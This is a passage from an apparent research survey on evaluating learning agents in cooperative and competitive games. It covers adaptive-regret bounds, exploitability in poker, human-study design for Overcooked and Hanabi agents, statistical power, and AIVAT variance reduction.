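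Fictitious play is a classic learning rule that breaks this condition. A player using it counts how often the other player has made each move and plays the best response to those frequencies. Suppose that the partner in an endless matching game uses this rule and the ego agent has played right 100 times. If the agent now tries left for 50 rounds, it scores nothing, because the rights still outnumber the lefts. If it kept playing left, it would start to earn a point per round after just over 100 rounds. After 10,000 rights, the same trial would need more than 10,000 rounds, so no fixed trial length is long enough for every history.

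Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a weaker condition. A partner is open-ended if committing to $e$ forever has the same long-run average after every possible history. The agent can then recover from any mistake, but recovery can take any amount of time. Fictitious play meets this condition in every fully cooperative game with a finite number of moves, if each comparison strategy repeats a single move.

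### Why no learner copes with every open-ended partner

Their main theorem is that this weaker condition isn't enough. For any learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner with which the algorithm's long-run adaptive regret per round is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2$$

where $N \ge 3$ is the number of moves and $\delta$ can be any positive number below $(N-2)/N$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Taking $\delta$ close to zero, the bound is about 0.06 with three moves and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of moves grows. With two moves it would be zero, so the theorem doesn't cover the two-move matching game.

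The proof uses a matching game with $N$ moves, where a match earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. Suppose the game has ten moves and the learner always commits to one of them eventually. If its partner chooses at random, every move matches a tenth of the time, so the learner has no reason to prefer any of them, but by some round, say the 1,000th, it has almost certainly committed to one. At least one of the ten moves, say move 7, has at most a one in ten chance of being its final choice.

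Suppose the random partner is replaced by one that plays at random for 1,000 rounds. After that, it plays 7 whenever the learner has just played 7, and otherwise keeps choosing at random. An agent that always played 7 would average 1 point per round in the long run. The learner has seen the same random play as before, so about nine times in ten it has settled on another move and earns 0.1 per round forever. Averaged over many runs, it earns at most about 0.2 per round, which leaves a regret of about 0.8. The partner is still open-ended, because it would start playing 7 too if the learner switched to 7 for good at any time.

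A learner that never stops exploring avoids this trap but scores badly against a different partner. Each time the learner changes its move, this partner works out how long it must wait for the learner to have almost certainly changed again. It plays at random for that long and only then starts to match. Any move would eventually earn 1 point per round if the learner kept to it, but the learner nearly always switches too soon. It sees only random play and averages 0.1, so its regret is about 0.9. The partner chooses its waits more cautiously after every switch, so that the chance of the learner ever outlasting one stays below $\delta$.

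Some learners decide at random whether to commit. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that such a learner never commits when its partner plays at random, and let $x = (N-2)/N - \delta$. The partner that exploits commitment causes a regret of at least $x - \gamma$, and the partner that exploits exploration causes at least $\gamma x$. The partner's designer can choose whichever does more damage. The learner does best to set $\gamma = x/(1+x)$, which makes the two bounds equal and leaves a regret of at least $x^2/(1+x)$. This is never less than $x^2/2$, the bound in the theorem.

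### Ruling out the worst partners

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest two changes. One is to the yardstick. Open-ended regret compares the agent's average with what a comparison strategy could still earn from the worst position that any earlier play could have led to:

$$R_{\text{oe}} = \max_{e \in E}\,\inf_{h} V(e,\sigma \mid h) - V(\pi,\sigma)$$

where $V$ is the long-run average reward per round. With either grim-trigger partner, the worst position is the one after the trigger, where every move earns 1. The coin-tossing agent averages 1.5, so its open-ended regret is −0.5. This removes the blame for an unlucky opening, but it doesn't escape the theorem. An open-ended partner has the same long-run value after every history, so the two regrets are equal and the same lower bound applies.

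The other change is to assume that the partner adapts for a reason, which Loftin and Oliehoek call rational adaptation. One version supposes that the partner uses the simplest strategy that does best given its beliefs about the ego agent. A partner certain that the agent would always play 1 would then not use a grim trigger, because always playing 1 earns as much and is simpler. Another version limits how many steps the players can take in reasoning about each other. Both restrictions are plausible for people as well as programs, but Loftin and Oliehoek left it to later work to find learning algorithms with guarantees under these restrictions.

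Results are more definite when the partner's memory is limited. Arora, Dekel and Tewari consider partners that react only to the agent's last $m$ moves. Their method plays each move for a block of more than $m$ rounds and learns only from the block's average, so the partner's reaction to the previous block has little effect on it. With the copying partner, five lefts and then five rights score 4 points each. The agent correctly learns that both moves work well, but loses 2 of the 10 possible points. If the agent chooses among a fixed number of moves, its regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

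That guarantee compares the agent only with single repeated moves. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues compare it with strategies that can react to history and change over time. Even a one-round limit on memory can be too weak a restriction, because players can encode older events in their latest moves. Liu and colleagues require the comparison strategy to change slowly and the influence of old moves on every player to fade quickly. When both players use tit-for-tat and cooperate, regret is low under this stronger comparison, but external regret keeps growing.

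Another approach assumes that partners already cooperate well among themselves. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) requires each partner to keep its external regret low with anyone, and any two partners to do nearly as well together as in some efficient equilibrium. A newcomer can still fail with such partners, because they may open with an agreed sequence of moves and stop cooperating with anyone who gets it wrong. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) applies the same model to conversational AI.

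*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) proves that these assumptions alone can't ensure cooperation, so it also gives the agent records of the partners playing with one another. The agent imitates the records for the opening rounds, then commits to a strategy to which a partner with low external regret will respond well. Imitating an opening takes far fewer records than imitating a whole game, because with two moves available to each player, three rounds can unfold in 64 ways and ten rounds in about a million. The paper also measures success by the partner's shortfall, which it calls altruistic regret.

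### Naming the opponents in advance

Powers and Shoham start from the view that an agent can't do well with every possible opponent, so its designer should say which ones it is for. They set three requirements, with the class of opponents left open:

- With any opponent from the chosen class, the agent's average reward comes within a small margin of the best response's.
- With a copy of itself, it does about as well as in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players.
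- With anyone else, it earns about as much as its safe value, the most it can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

The agent must meet these targets with high probability, and the number of rounds it needs must not grow too fast as the margin shrinks. In the matching game the safe value is 5, because an agent that flips a coin in every round matches half the time on average, whatever its partner does. The following agent's score of 0 with the copying partner is therefore a failure, even if its designer didn't intend it for reactive partners.

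Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, extend the requirements to games with more players and to opponents with limited memory. They start the comparison only after an initial period of exploration, because some opponents play grim triggers, which respond to a single move by defecting forever. In their example, one opponent cooperates until the agent defects and another cooperates until the agent cooperates, so no agent can get the best possible result with both.

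Both papers also tested algorithms on a large collection of games. Powers and Shoham reported average rewards over the last 20,000 rounds of 200,000-round matches. Their algorithm earned the most against every opponent shown except itself. Against it, a strategy called BullyMixed did better, because BullyMixed commits to the outcome it prefers and their algorithm gives way. When each algorithm played a copy of itself, theirs came a close second. These averages are good evidence of how well the algorithms eventually do, but they leave out what the algorithms lost while learning, which may be most of what matters in a short game.

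### Exploitability

In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, exploitability measures how far an agent falls below the safe value in the worst case. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, define it as the extra amount that an opponent could win by playing the best response to the agent, compared with what the opponent would win at equilibrium:

$$\varepsilon(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} v(\sigma, \pi) - v^*$$

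Here $v$ is the opponent's average winnings and $v^*$ is its equilibrium value. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Computing exploitability exactly requires finding the best response, which is barely feasible in two-player limit Texas Hold'em and infeasible in much larger games.

Taking advantage of a weak opponent usually means becoming exploitable. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Choosing at random wins nothing on average and has an exploitability of 0. Always playing paper wins 0.25 per round, but an opponent that noticed could play scissors and win 1 per round. An agent that plays paper half the time and chooses at random otherwise wins 0.125 per round, with an exploitability of 0.5.

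StratFormer is a neural network trained to strike this balance in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards. It learned to play close to the equilibrium against strong opponents and closer to the best response against weak ones. Caen and colleagues tested it against 12 opponents it had not faced in training and compared its winnings with those of an equilibrium player dealt the same cards. It won 0.106 big blinds (the game's betting unit) more per hand on average, but it did worse than the equilibrium player against four of the 12. Most of the gain came from one wild opponent, against which it won 0.821 more per hand, and without that opponent the average gain would have been about 0.04.

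Against an equilibrium opponent, StratFormer won 0.050 less per hand than the equilibrium player did. This is a useful check, but a small loss doesn't establish low exploitability, because an equilibrium opponent isn't designed to exploit StratFormer's weaknesses. A cleverer opponent could imitate the wild player for a while and then exploit StratFormer's response. The worst opponent for an adaptive agent is one that plans around how the agent adapts.

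Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe methods that deviate from equilibrium only as far as they can while guaranteeing the safe value on average. Because nobody knows the exact equilibrium in large games, Jeary and Turrini replace the safe value with the worst-case result of the approximate strategy the agent starts from. Davis, Burch and Bowling, in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, object that exploitability ignores how likely the worst case is. An agent with an obscure flaw can be as exploitable as one with an obvious flaw, though real opponents would find the obvious flaw much sooner.

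Guaranteeing the safe value can let an opponent exploit an agent in games that aren't purely competitive. Powers, Shoham and Vu give the example of Chicken, where a player that dares earns 4 if the other yields, and both earn 0 if both dare. Yielding guarantees at least 1. An opponent that knows the agent insists on its safe value can dare every time, forcing the agent to yield.

### What a test report has to state

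A single regret figure means little until the reader knows the partners, the number of rounds and the comparison strategy. These are the shortfalls of two agents with the copying partner, the same ten rounds in every case:

| Compared with | Following agent (scores 0) | Fixed agent (scores 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed move against the partner's actual moves | 5 | 0 |
| Best fixed move, with the partner responding | 10 | 1 |
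| Safe value | 5 | −4 |

Regret also depends on which strategies are on the comparison list. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, always cooperating has zero regret if the list contains only strategies that repeat the same move every round. Cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round earns 31, compared with 30 for always cooperating, so adding that strategy to the list raises the regret to 1.

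When the partner uses fictitious play, the number of rounds can reverse a ranking, as it did with the learning partner. Suppose a match on left is worth 2 points to each player, a match on right is worth 1, and the partner has seen 100 rounds of right. An agent that switches to left scores nothing for 51 rounds and 2 points per round after that, so it takes 102 rounds to catch up with an agent that stays with right.

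The size of the bound in Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem depends on the game being endless. If the partner in their proof plays at random for the first 1,000 rounds and the test lasts 500, every agent has the same expected score with it, so none has any regret. But one early move can still cause a loss that lasts until the end of a test, even a test of ten rounds, because a partner that takes longer than the test to recover is no better than a grim trigger.

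The theorem also depends on the worst possible partner. Whoever designs that partner has to know the learner's program, though not its random choices, and a different learner would need a different partner. The theorem doesn't show that such partners are common. For example, when the partner in the matching game uses fictitious play, an agent that picks a move and keeps to it loses at most about one point. If the learner decides at random whether to commit, the worst partner may not be one a computer could run. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether a learning program could avoid adaptive regret with every open-ended partner that is itself a program.

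With a simulated partner, adaptive regret is easy to measure over a short list of comparison strategies. The tester runs each strategy from the first round with a fresh copy of the partner, then subtracts the agent's score from the best strategy's score. A person who has already played with the agent can't go back to the first round, so with human partners the tester has to estimate the comparison scores from other people's games.

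## Games with human players

People remember earlier games, so a comparison of agents depends on who plays, in what order, for how long and for what reward.

### How researchers run a human study

Most researchers recruit online. Shih and colleagues found 40 of their 50 players through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and the other 10 locally. They accepted only Prolific users from the United States and Canada, because a slow connection would disrupt a real-time cooking game. Hanabi takes longer to learn, so Hu and colleagues used Reddit, game forums, chat groups and Facebook advertisements to look for people who already played it.

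Participants then learn the rules. Shih and colleagues gave them written instructions, a video and a three-question quiz. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested Hanabi agents with 241 people and turned away anyone who got too many questions about the rules wrong. Each person played four games with an agent, and the researchers left out the first as practice. Leaving out the first game is reasonable when the agents don't change, but with an adaptive agent, much of the adapting may happen in that game, so it is better for people to practise alone or with an unrelated partner.

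People also get better during a session, which favours whichever agent they meet last. Researchers therefore randomise the order of the agents or alternate between them.

People's beliefs about a partner can affect how they play and what they say afterwards, so Siu and colleagues called the agents only "first bot" and "second bot". Hu and colleagues hid whether a partner was a program. They gave every player a random username, switched off the chat and made their agents pause before each move, for longer when several moves looked about equally good. In Overcooked, agents also have an unfair speed advantage. They can act ten times a second, while people manage three or four actions, so researchers slowed the TALENTS agent to a human pace when testing it with people.

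Players' pay usually includes a bonus for points, to keep them trying. Researchers record the team's score and give the players a questionnaire. The TALENTS questionnaire covered workload, trust, satisfaction, coordination and how smoothly the team worked together, mostly on seven-point scales.

| Study | People | Partners each person met | Games per person | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shih and colleagues, Overcooked | 50 | Five adaptive agents | Ten of 40 seconds | Minimum wage |
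| Hu and colleagues, Hanabi with strangers | 56 | Two agents and one human expert | Three | $40 or $80 gift card |
| Hu and colleagues, Hanabi with experts | Not stated | Two agents | Up to 20 | $0.60 per point |
| TALENTS, Overcooked | 119 | Three agents | Three of four minutes | $7, plus up to $3 |
| Siu and colleagues (2025), Hanabi | 241 | Two of eight agents | Eight | $5, plus $1 per point of the average score |

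### Fifty people and five adaptive agents

Shih and colleagues used the Counter Circuit kitchen and the same five agents as in their static test with cloned cooks. Each person met the agents in random order and played two games with each, one before the agent adapted to that person's moves and one after.

The low-rank agent scored highest after adapting, with 26 ± 2 points. The non-linear agent was the only other one to reach 20. The low-rank agent's lead over each of the others was statistically significant (p < 0.05), meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if the agents were equally good.

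An average score of 26 points is 1.3 soups in 40 seconds. If the margin is a standard error over 50 people, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 14. Most pairs probably served one or two soups, and one delivery just before the end could double a pair's score.

The comparison between agents is fair, because every person played with all five in random order. The comparison between the first and second game with each agent is much weaker, because by the second game the person had more practice with the controls, the kitchen and that agent's habits. Randomising the order of the agents doesn't correct for this.

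The same thing can happen in the matching game. Suppose a person who doesn't know how the fixed agent plays opens with right, sees it play left, and plays left from then on. The score rises from 9 in the first game to 10 in the second, although the agent cannot adapt. A before-and-after design would attribute this gain to the agent.

The low-rank agent's high score in the second game might also come from a better starting policy. It had to predict human play from few records before it played with anyone, and an agent that cooks well in general would score well without adjusting to its partner. The low-rank agent was the best of the five partners in a second game, but the study doesn't show how much of the 26 points came from adapting.

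### Separating the agent's learning from the person's

The most direct control is a frozen copy, the same agent with its updates switched off. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the average scores in the first and second game with the adaptive agent, and $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the scores with the frozen copy, the gain from adapting is

$$\Delta = (A_2 - A_1) - (F_2 - F_1)$$

Suppose that scores rise from $A_1 = 18$ to $A_2 = 26$ with the adaptive agent and from $F_1 = 18$ to $F_2 = 23$ with the frozen copy. People's own practice accounts for 5 of the 8 points gained with the adaptive agent, and the agent's adaptation accounts for the other 3. The two agents are identical until the first update, so $A_1$ and $F_1$ differ only by chance. The tester can therefore compare only $A_2$ with $F_2$, which is also less noisy.

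This difference includes the effect of the agent's changes on the person. Someone who has just learned the agent's habits may lose points when those habits change, just as the following agent and the copying partner miss each other in every round of the matching game. The difference is the right quantity to measure when deciding whether to switch adaptation on. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of this research, records whether adaptation in each study runs one way or both ways. With a frozen copy of the agent, it runs one way because only the person can adjust.

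Each person can play with both versions or with only one. If people play with both, half should start with the adaptive agent and half with the frozen copy. They may still carry over what they learned about the first version's habits to the second, because both versions start out as the same agent. Using separate groups avoids this problem but needs more people.

Comparing an agent with a frozen copy of itself cannot show whether it adapted to a particular person, because refitting it to anyone's play might improve it, especially if it trained mostly with programs. A yoked control tests for this. Each person in one group plays with an agent that updates on that person's moves. That person is matched with someone in a second group, whose agent receives exactly the same updates and so adapts to somebody else's play. If both groups improve equally, the agent has learned about people in general.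 Neither Shih and colleagues nor the TALENTS paper used a frozen or a yoked control with human players.

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) varied how fast a machine adapted to a human player. The person chose a number $h$ by moving a mouse or a finger, while the machine chose a number $m$. The person saw only a bar on the screen, whose height was their own cost, and tried to make it as short as possible. The machine kept adjusting $m$ to reduce its own cost, $\frac{1}{2}m^2 - hm + h^2$, which for any given $h$ is lowest when $m = h$.

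Twenty people played against the machine at seven adaptation speeds, the lowest of which was zero. Each person played two trials at each speed, in a random order that differed between people, so practice could not favour the fast settings. At the slowest speeds, the players ended up near the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can lower its cost by changing its own number alone. At the fastest speeds, the machine's number followed the person's almost at once, so the person was in effect choosing both numbers, and the outcome moved to a different equilibrium with a lower cost for the person. This is good evidence that the machine's adaptation caused the change, since only its speed differed between trials.

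*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) repeated the design with 30 people and five speeds and found the same shift. In a second experiment, which displayed the person's cost differently, play at the slower speeds moved further towards the Nash equilibrium. Two studies of the same agent can therefore disagree if they show the player different displays.

In another experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine changed its rule for responding to the person. After each pair of trials, it kept whatever change had lowered its own cost. Over ten rounds, 20 other people moved close to the outcome that was best for the machine and worse for them, although each responded sensibly to the costs they saw. An agent's score can therefore rise because it has learned to steer people, much as the shaper steered its naive opponent in the prisoner's dilemma.

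### Hanabi with strangers and experts

Hu and colleagues ran two Hanabi experiments, which suit different questions. Their agent, piKL3, combines a human-like policy with a search for better moves. They compared it with a simpler agent, the best response to their model that imitates human players. Neither agent learns from one game to the next.

The experiment with strangers tested how well each agent plays with a new partner. The 56 volunteers each played one game with piKL3, one with the simpler agent and one with a human expert, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each expert had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The researchers paid the experts for waiting time as well as playing time, since a volunteer could arrive at any time during a session.

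| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Both agents scored higher on average than the human experts did with the same volunteers. Hu and colleagues describe this as outperforming experts, but the margins of error are wide, and the agents' lead comes entirely from games with weaker players. Experts were much better partners for other experts, who share well-known conventions and can quickly identify the ones a stranger uses. Much of the variation in scores comes from whether a team lost all its lives. The two agents' scores were too close to rank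 one above the other.

With only one game per partner, the experiment could show little about how people adapt to an agent. Hu and colleagues therefore recruited experts to play up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents and starting with a randomly chosen one. The experts knew which agent they were playing with, so they could learn its habits, but the test was no longer blind. They averaged 21.21 ± 0.59 points over 111 games with the simpler agent and 22.23 ± 0.52 over 113 games with piKL3. They reached a perfect 25 in 23 per cent of games with the simpler agent and 32 per cent with piKL3.

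Alternating the agents handles the experts' growing experience well, because each agent gets about as many early games as late ones. The researchers reported only overall averages. Scores by game number would have shown whether the experts were still improving with either agent after ten games. They would also have shown any slow start, which might matter more to a new user than the average over a whole session.

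### TALENTS with people

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* compares TALENTS, which keeps updating its guess about its partner's type, with two other agents in the paper's harder version of Overcooked. One is GAMMA, which, like TALENTS, trains with simulated partners from a generative model. The other is a best response to a whole population of training partners.

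The study used a mixed design in which each person was assigned one of three kitchens and played a four-minute round there with every agent. Comparing agents within each person removes the effect of skill differences between people, and using one kitchen per person keeps the session to about 30 minutes. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both other agents (p = 0.003 for the overall difference between agents). People also rated its teamwork as smoother and trusted it more than the population best response, but its ratings weren't clearly different from GAMMA's.

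The study had 119 participants, but the analysis used fewer. The researchers removed inactive players from the scores and removed the questionnaires of people who failed trap questions, which check whether someone is reading. The reported statistics, F(2,166) for scores and F(2,122) for ratings, imply about 86 and 64 people respectively, if the researchers used the standard form of the test. Removing inactive players is sensible when somebody has left the computer, but a person may also stop trying because the partner is hopeless, and dropping that game would overstate the partner's performance.

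The human study also left out the version of TALENTS that cannot abandon an early belief about its partner. The results with people therefore support the agent as a whole, including its training, but don't show how much its ability to adapt contributed. Testing a frozen TALENTS that kept its first guess for the whole round would have added one four-minute round per person.

### Scores and preferences

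In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play Hanabi with a hand-written program and with a learned agent, without telling them which was which. The scores were not statistically different, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they found it unpredictable and untrustworthy, even when the team did well.

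The 2025 study by Siu and colleagues tried to find out what people's ratings depend on. After playing with each agent, people rated it on statements such as "I understand the bot's intentions", and the researchers added six of these answers into a teamwork rating. The correlation between game score and teamwork rating was 0.35, so scores accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in ratings. When the researchers excluded an agent that moved at random, which everyone disliked, the correlation was 0.20, and scores accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation.

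Players could also click a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable. Of the clicks after the agent played a card, 43 per cent were for cards it should have known were unplayable. Of the clicks after a discard, 13 per cent were for cards it should have known were playable. Such mistakes may lower the score by a point or not at all, but they are easy to see, and they suggest to the human that the agent hasn't understood the game.

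Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding a known playable card one percentage point more often goes with a rating 9 points lower out of 35. Apart from the random agent, none of their agents did this more than about half a per cent of the time, so the estimate extends beyond the data. An agent's score with copies of itself predicted ratings better than the human team's score did, as they emphasise, but only with the random agent included (0.45 against 0.35). Without it, the human team's score predicted ratings slightly better (0.20 against 0.17). The study had only eight agents, and any measure taken from games between programs has one value per agent, so the many human ratings make these correlations look more certain than they are.

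The most popular agents in this study were three versions of off-belief learning, which also scored very well with copies of themselves. So people don't necessarily dislike learned agents, and scores and preferences don't always conflict. Ratings and scores also broadly agreed in the TALENTS study and in ZSC-Eval, which tested five training methods with people. This may be partly because the Overcooked agents in those two studies differed more in skill. A partner that blocks a corridor both lowers the score and annoys the person playing.

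Researchers are still working out how to measure the experience of playing with an agent. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, developed with 409 participants in three studies. In one of them, 94 people each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. Ratings of the human partners give a baseline for judging the agents, since a 4 out of 7 is not a poor score for an agent if people also give strangers a 4.

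### How many games a comparison needs

Human studies are small and Hanabi scores are noisy, so real differences between agents can easily go undetected. A researcher can estimate in advance how many games will be enough. Suppose that scores with two agents have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ from game to game, and that the true difference between the averages is $\delta$. The number of games needed with each agent is about

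$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 keeps the risk of declaring a difference between equally good agents at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$.

The results of Hu and colleagues' expert games supply the standard deviations. Multiplying each standard error by the square root of the number of games gives $0.59 \times \sqrt{111} \approx 6.2$ for the simpler agent and $0.52 \times \sqrt{113} \approx 5.5$ for piKL3. For a difference of one point, the formula gives

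$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (6.2^2 + 5.5^2)}{1^2} \approx 540$$

The study had about a fifth of that. Its p-value for the difference in scores was 0.097, which Hu and colleagues call strongly suggestive. That value corresponds to a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.19. Detecting a difference of two points would take only 135 games with each agent, because doubling the difference cuts the number of games needed to a quarter.

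The formula treats all games as independent, but the 224 games came from experts who played up to 20 each. If some experts are better players overall, having each expert play equally often with both agents cancels much of the difference in skill, and the study needs fewer games than the formula suggests. If some experts do much better with one agent than with the other, extra games from the same people add little, and the study needs more experts.

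The same formula gives the number of people needed to add a frozen copy to a study like Shih and colleagues'. If the standard deviation is 14 points, as their margin suggests, and the true gain from adapting is 5 points, or a quarter of a soup, separate groups would need about 125 people for each version. If everyone plays with both versions, and a person's scores with the two have a correlation of 0.5, about 63 people are enough in total. Subtracting the first-game scores as well would raise the total to about 125, because it adds the noise of two more games. Making the games longer would be cheaper, since one lucky soup would then matter less.

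### Taking luck out of poker results

Poker is much noisier, because the result of each hand depends so much on the cards. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Claudico, a program that played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against four professionals over seven days. It lost more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

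In Burch and colleagues' simulated matches, the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. By a rough calculation, the average over 80,000 hands then has a standard error of $13/\sqrt{80{,}000} \approx 0.046$ big blinds per hand. Claudico's loss of 0.09 per hand is only about twice that standard error.

Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT, estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts it. The tester needs a value function, which roughly estimates how much a player can expect to win from any position. At each random event, the tester averages the value over all possible outcomes, subtracts the value of the actual outcome, and adds the difference to the result of the hand.

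Suppose a coin flip decides a game, with heads winning 10 chips and tails losing 10. The value function estimates heads at 8 and tails at −8, so the average before the flip is 0. After heads, the correction is −8 and the corrected result is 2. After tails, the correction is 8 and the corrected result is −2. The average is still 0, but each result is now only 2 chips away from it. A bad value function that estimated heads at −3 and tails at 3 would give corrected results of 13 and −13. These are noisier than the original results, but their average is still correct because the corrections average zero.

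AIVAT corrects for the deal in this way and also for the program's own choices. Good poker players bet partly at random, and the tester can look up how likely the program was to make each bet. AIVAT can't correct for people's choices because nobody knows their probabilities. It also averages over all the cards the program might have held, as Bowling and colleagues did to reuse recorded hands. In a million simulated hands of no-limit Hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 26.0 to 8.1 chips, so a tester would need about a tenth as many hands. Correcting for the deal alone cut it only to 21.3.

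AIVAT reduces the standard deviation more when its value function fits the players better. In Leduc Hold'em, it removed 99.8 per cent when both sides played the strategy behind the value function, and 75 per cent when the opponent called and raised at random. People also play differently from the program, so AIVAT probably loses some precision in human matches.

The corrections average zero only if the tester chooses the value function before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, instead adjusted the value function on 10,000 published hands between the poker program Pluribus and human players until the corrected results varied as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They cannot all have won, since one player's winnings are another's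 losses, and players regard even 100 as an immense win rate. By adjusting the function for each player separately, Kim and Sandholm could also make every player appear to have won, or every player appear to have lost, on the same hands.

Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the value function is uncertain. They report that this reduces the number of hands needed by 43 per cent compared with their own unweighted estimate, which was noisier than the raw winnings. Compared with the raw winnings, the reduction is about 27 per cent. The weighting can also introduce a small bias. They didn't have Pluribus's move probabilities, so they could correct only for the cards. The standard error for Pluribus was 75 with their method, compared with 25 when the program's developers used AIVAT with those probabilities. Researchers planning a human study should therefore have the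 agent store the probability of every move it could have made.

### Professionals against a fixed strategy

Pluribus is also a useful case because only the human players could adapt. Shih and colleagues point out that its developers describe such programs as playing a fixed strategy that doesn't respond to opponents' tendencies. Each hand had five humans and Pluribus at the table, and 13 people shared the human seats, so each of them played about 3,800 hands on average. That gave them time to look for a flaw, and Pluribus would not adjust its strategy in response.

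Before correction, Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88, which is consistent with both a strong win and a heavy loss. After AIVAT, the estimate was a win of 48 with a standard error of 25. This is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is significant in the one-sided test usual for these matches but just short of significance in a two-sided one. The correction made the 10,000 hands as precise as about 124,000 uncorrected ones, since the number of hands needed for a given precision falls with the square of the standard error.

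This is good evidence that a fixed strategy can beat strong players who have thousands of hands to study it. The program never tried to exploit anyone, so it avoided the openings that exploiting others creates. The result is weaker evidence that the players learned nothing. If they had learned, the program's winnings would have fallen over the match, and an average over all the hands can't show that. If the match is split in half, each half has a standard error of about 35, so the difference between them has a standard error of 50, which is larger than the program's estimated win rate. Even with AIVAT, a match would need about 78,000 hands to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of 50 from the first half to the second. The usual standard errors also assume that every hand is an independent draw from the same players, which is no longer true once people start to adapt.

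## Whether the three tests rank agents alike

Games with people are slow and noisy, so a tester would gladly use a cheaper test if it put the agents in the same order. A few studies have scored the same agents in more than one way, which makes it possible to check. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ agents it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s places in the two rankings. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

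### Predicting moves and scoring points in Hanabi

The Hanabi challenge run by Dizdarević and colleagues has both an offline and a static part. Entrants play with the human proxies and can also predict the moves in unpublished human games. This was the leaderboard in 2025:

| Method | Two players: mean score | Median score | Loss | Three players: mean score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (OBL) | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | – | – |
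| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 29.89 |
| Fictitious co-play (FCP) | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 5.97 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 6.40 |
| Clone that then practised | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 0.80 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 8.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – | 14.62 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | – | 14.38 | – |
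| Behaviour cloning | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0.70 |
| *Human proxies* | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 0.62 |
| *Best response to a clone of all the data* | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 | 18.80 | 7.53 |

Other-Play trains an agent not to rely on arbitrary choices, such as treating one card colour differently from another. The clone that then practised was trained the same way as the proxies, but on far fewer games. The last two rows are reference points, because those agents had access to the whole collection of human games, while the entrants had only the 3,079 public ones.

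With two players, behaviour cloning has the lowest loss of any entrant and also the lowest score. Across the seven methods with both figures, the squared differences in rank add up to 68, which gives a rank correlation $\rho$ of −0.21. Two unrelated rankings of seven agents would often have a correlation 0.4 away from zero, so this value is not evidence that a low loss goes with a low score. But it is hard to reconcile with using the loss as a stand-in for reward. With three players, $\rho$ is −0.14 over six methods.

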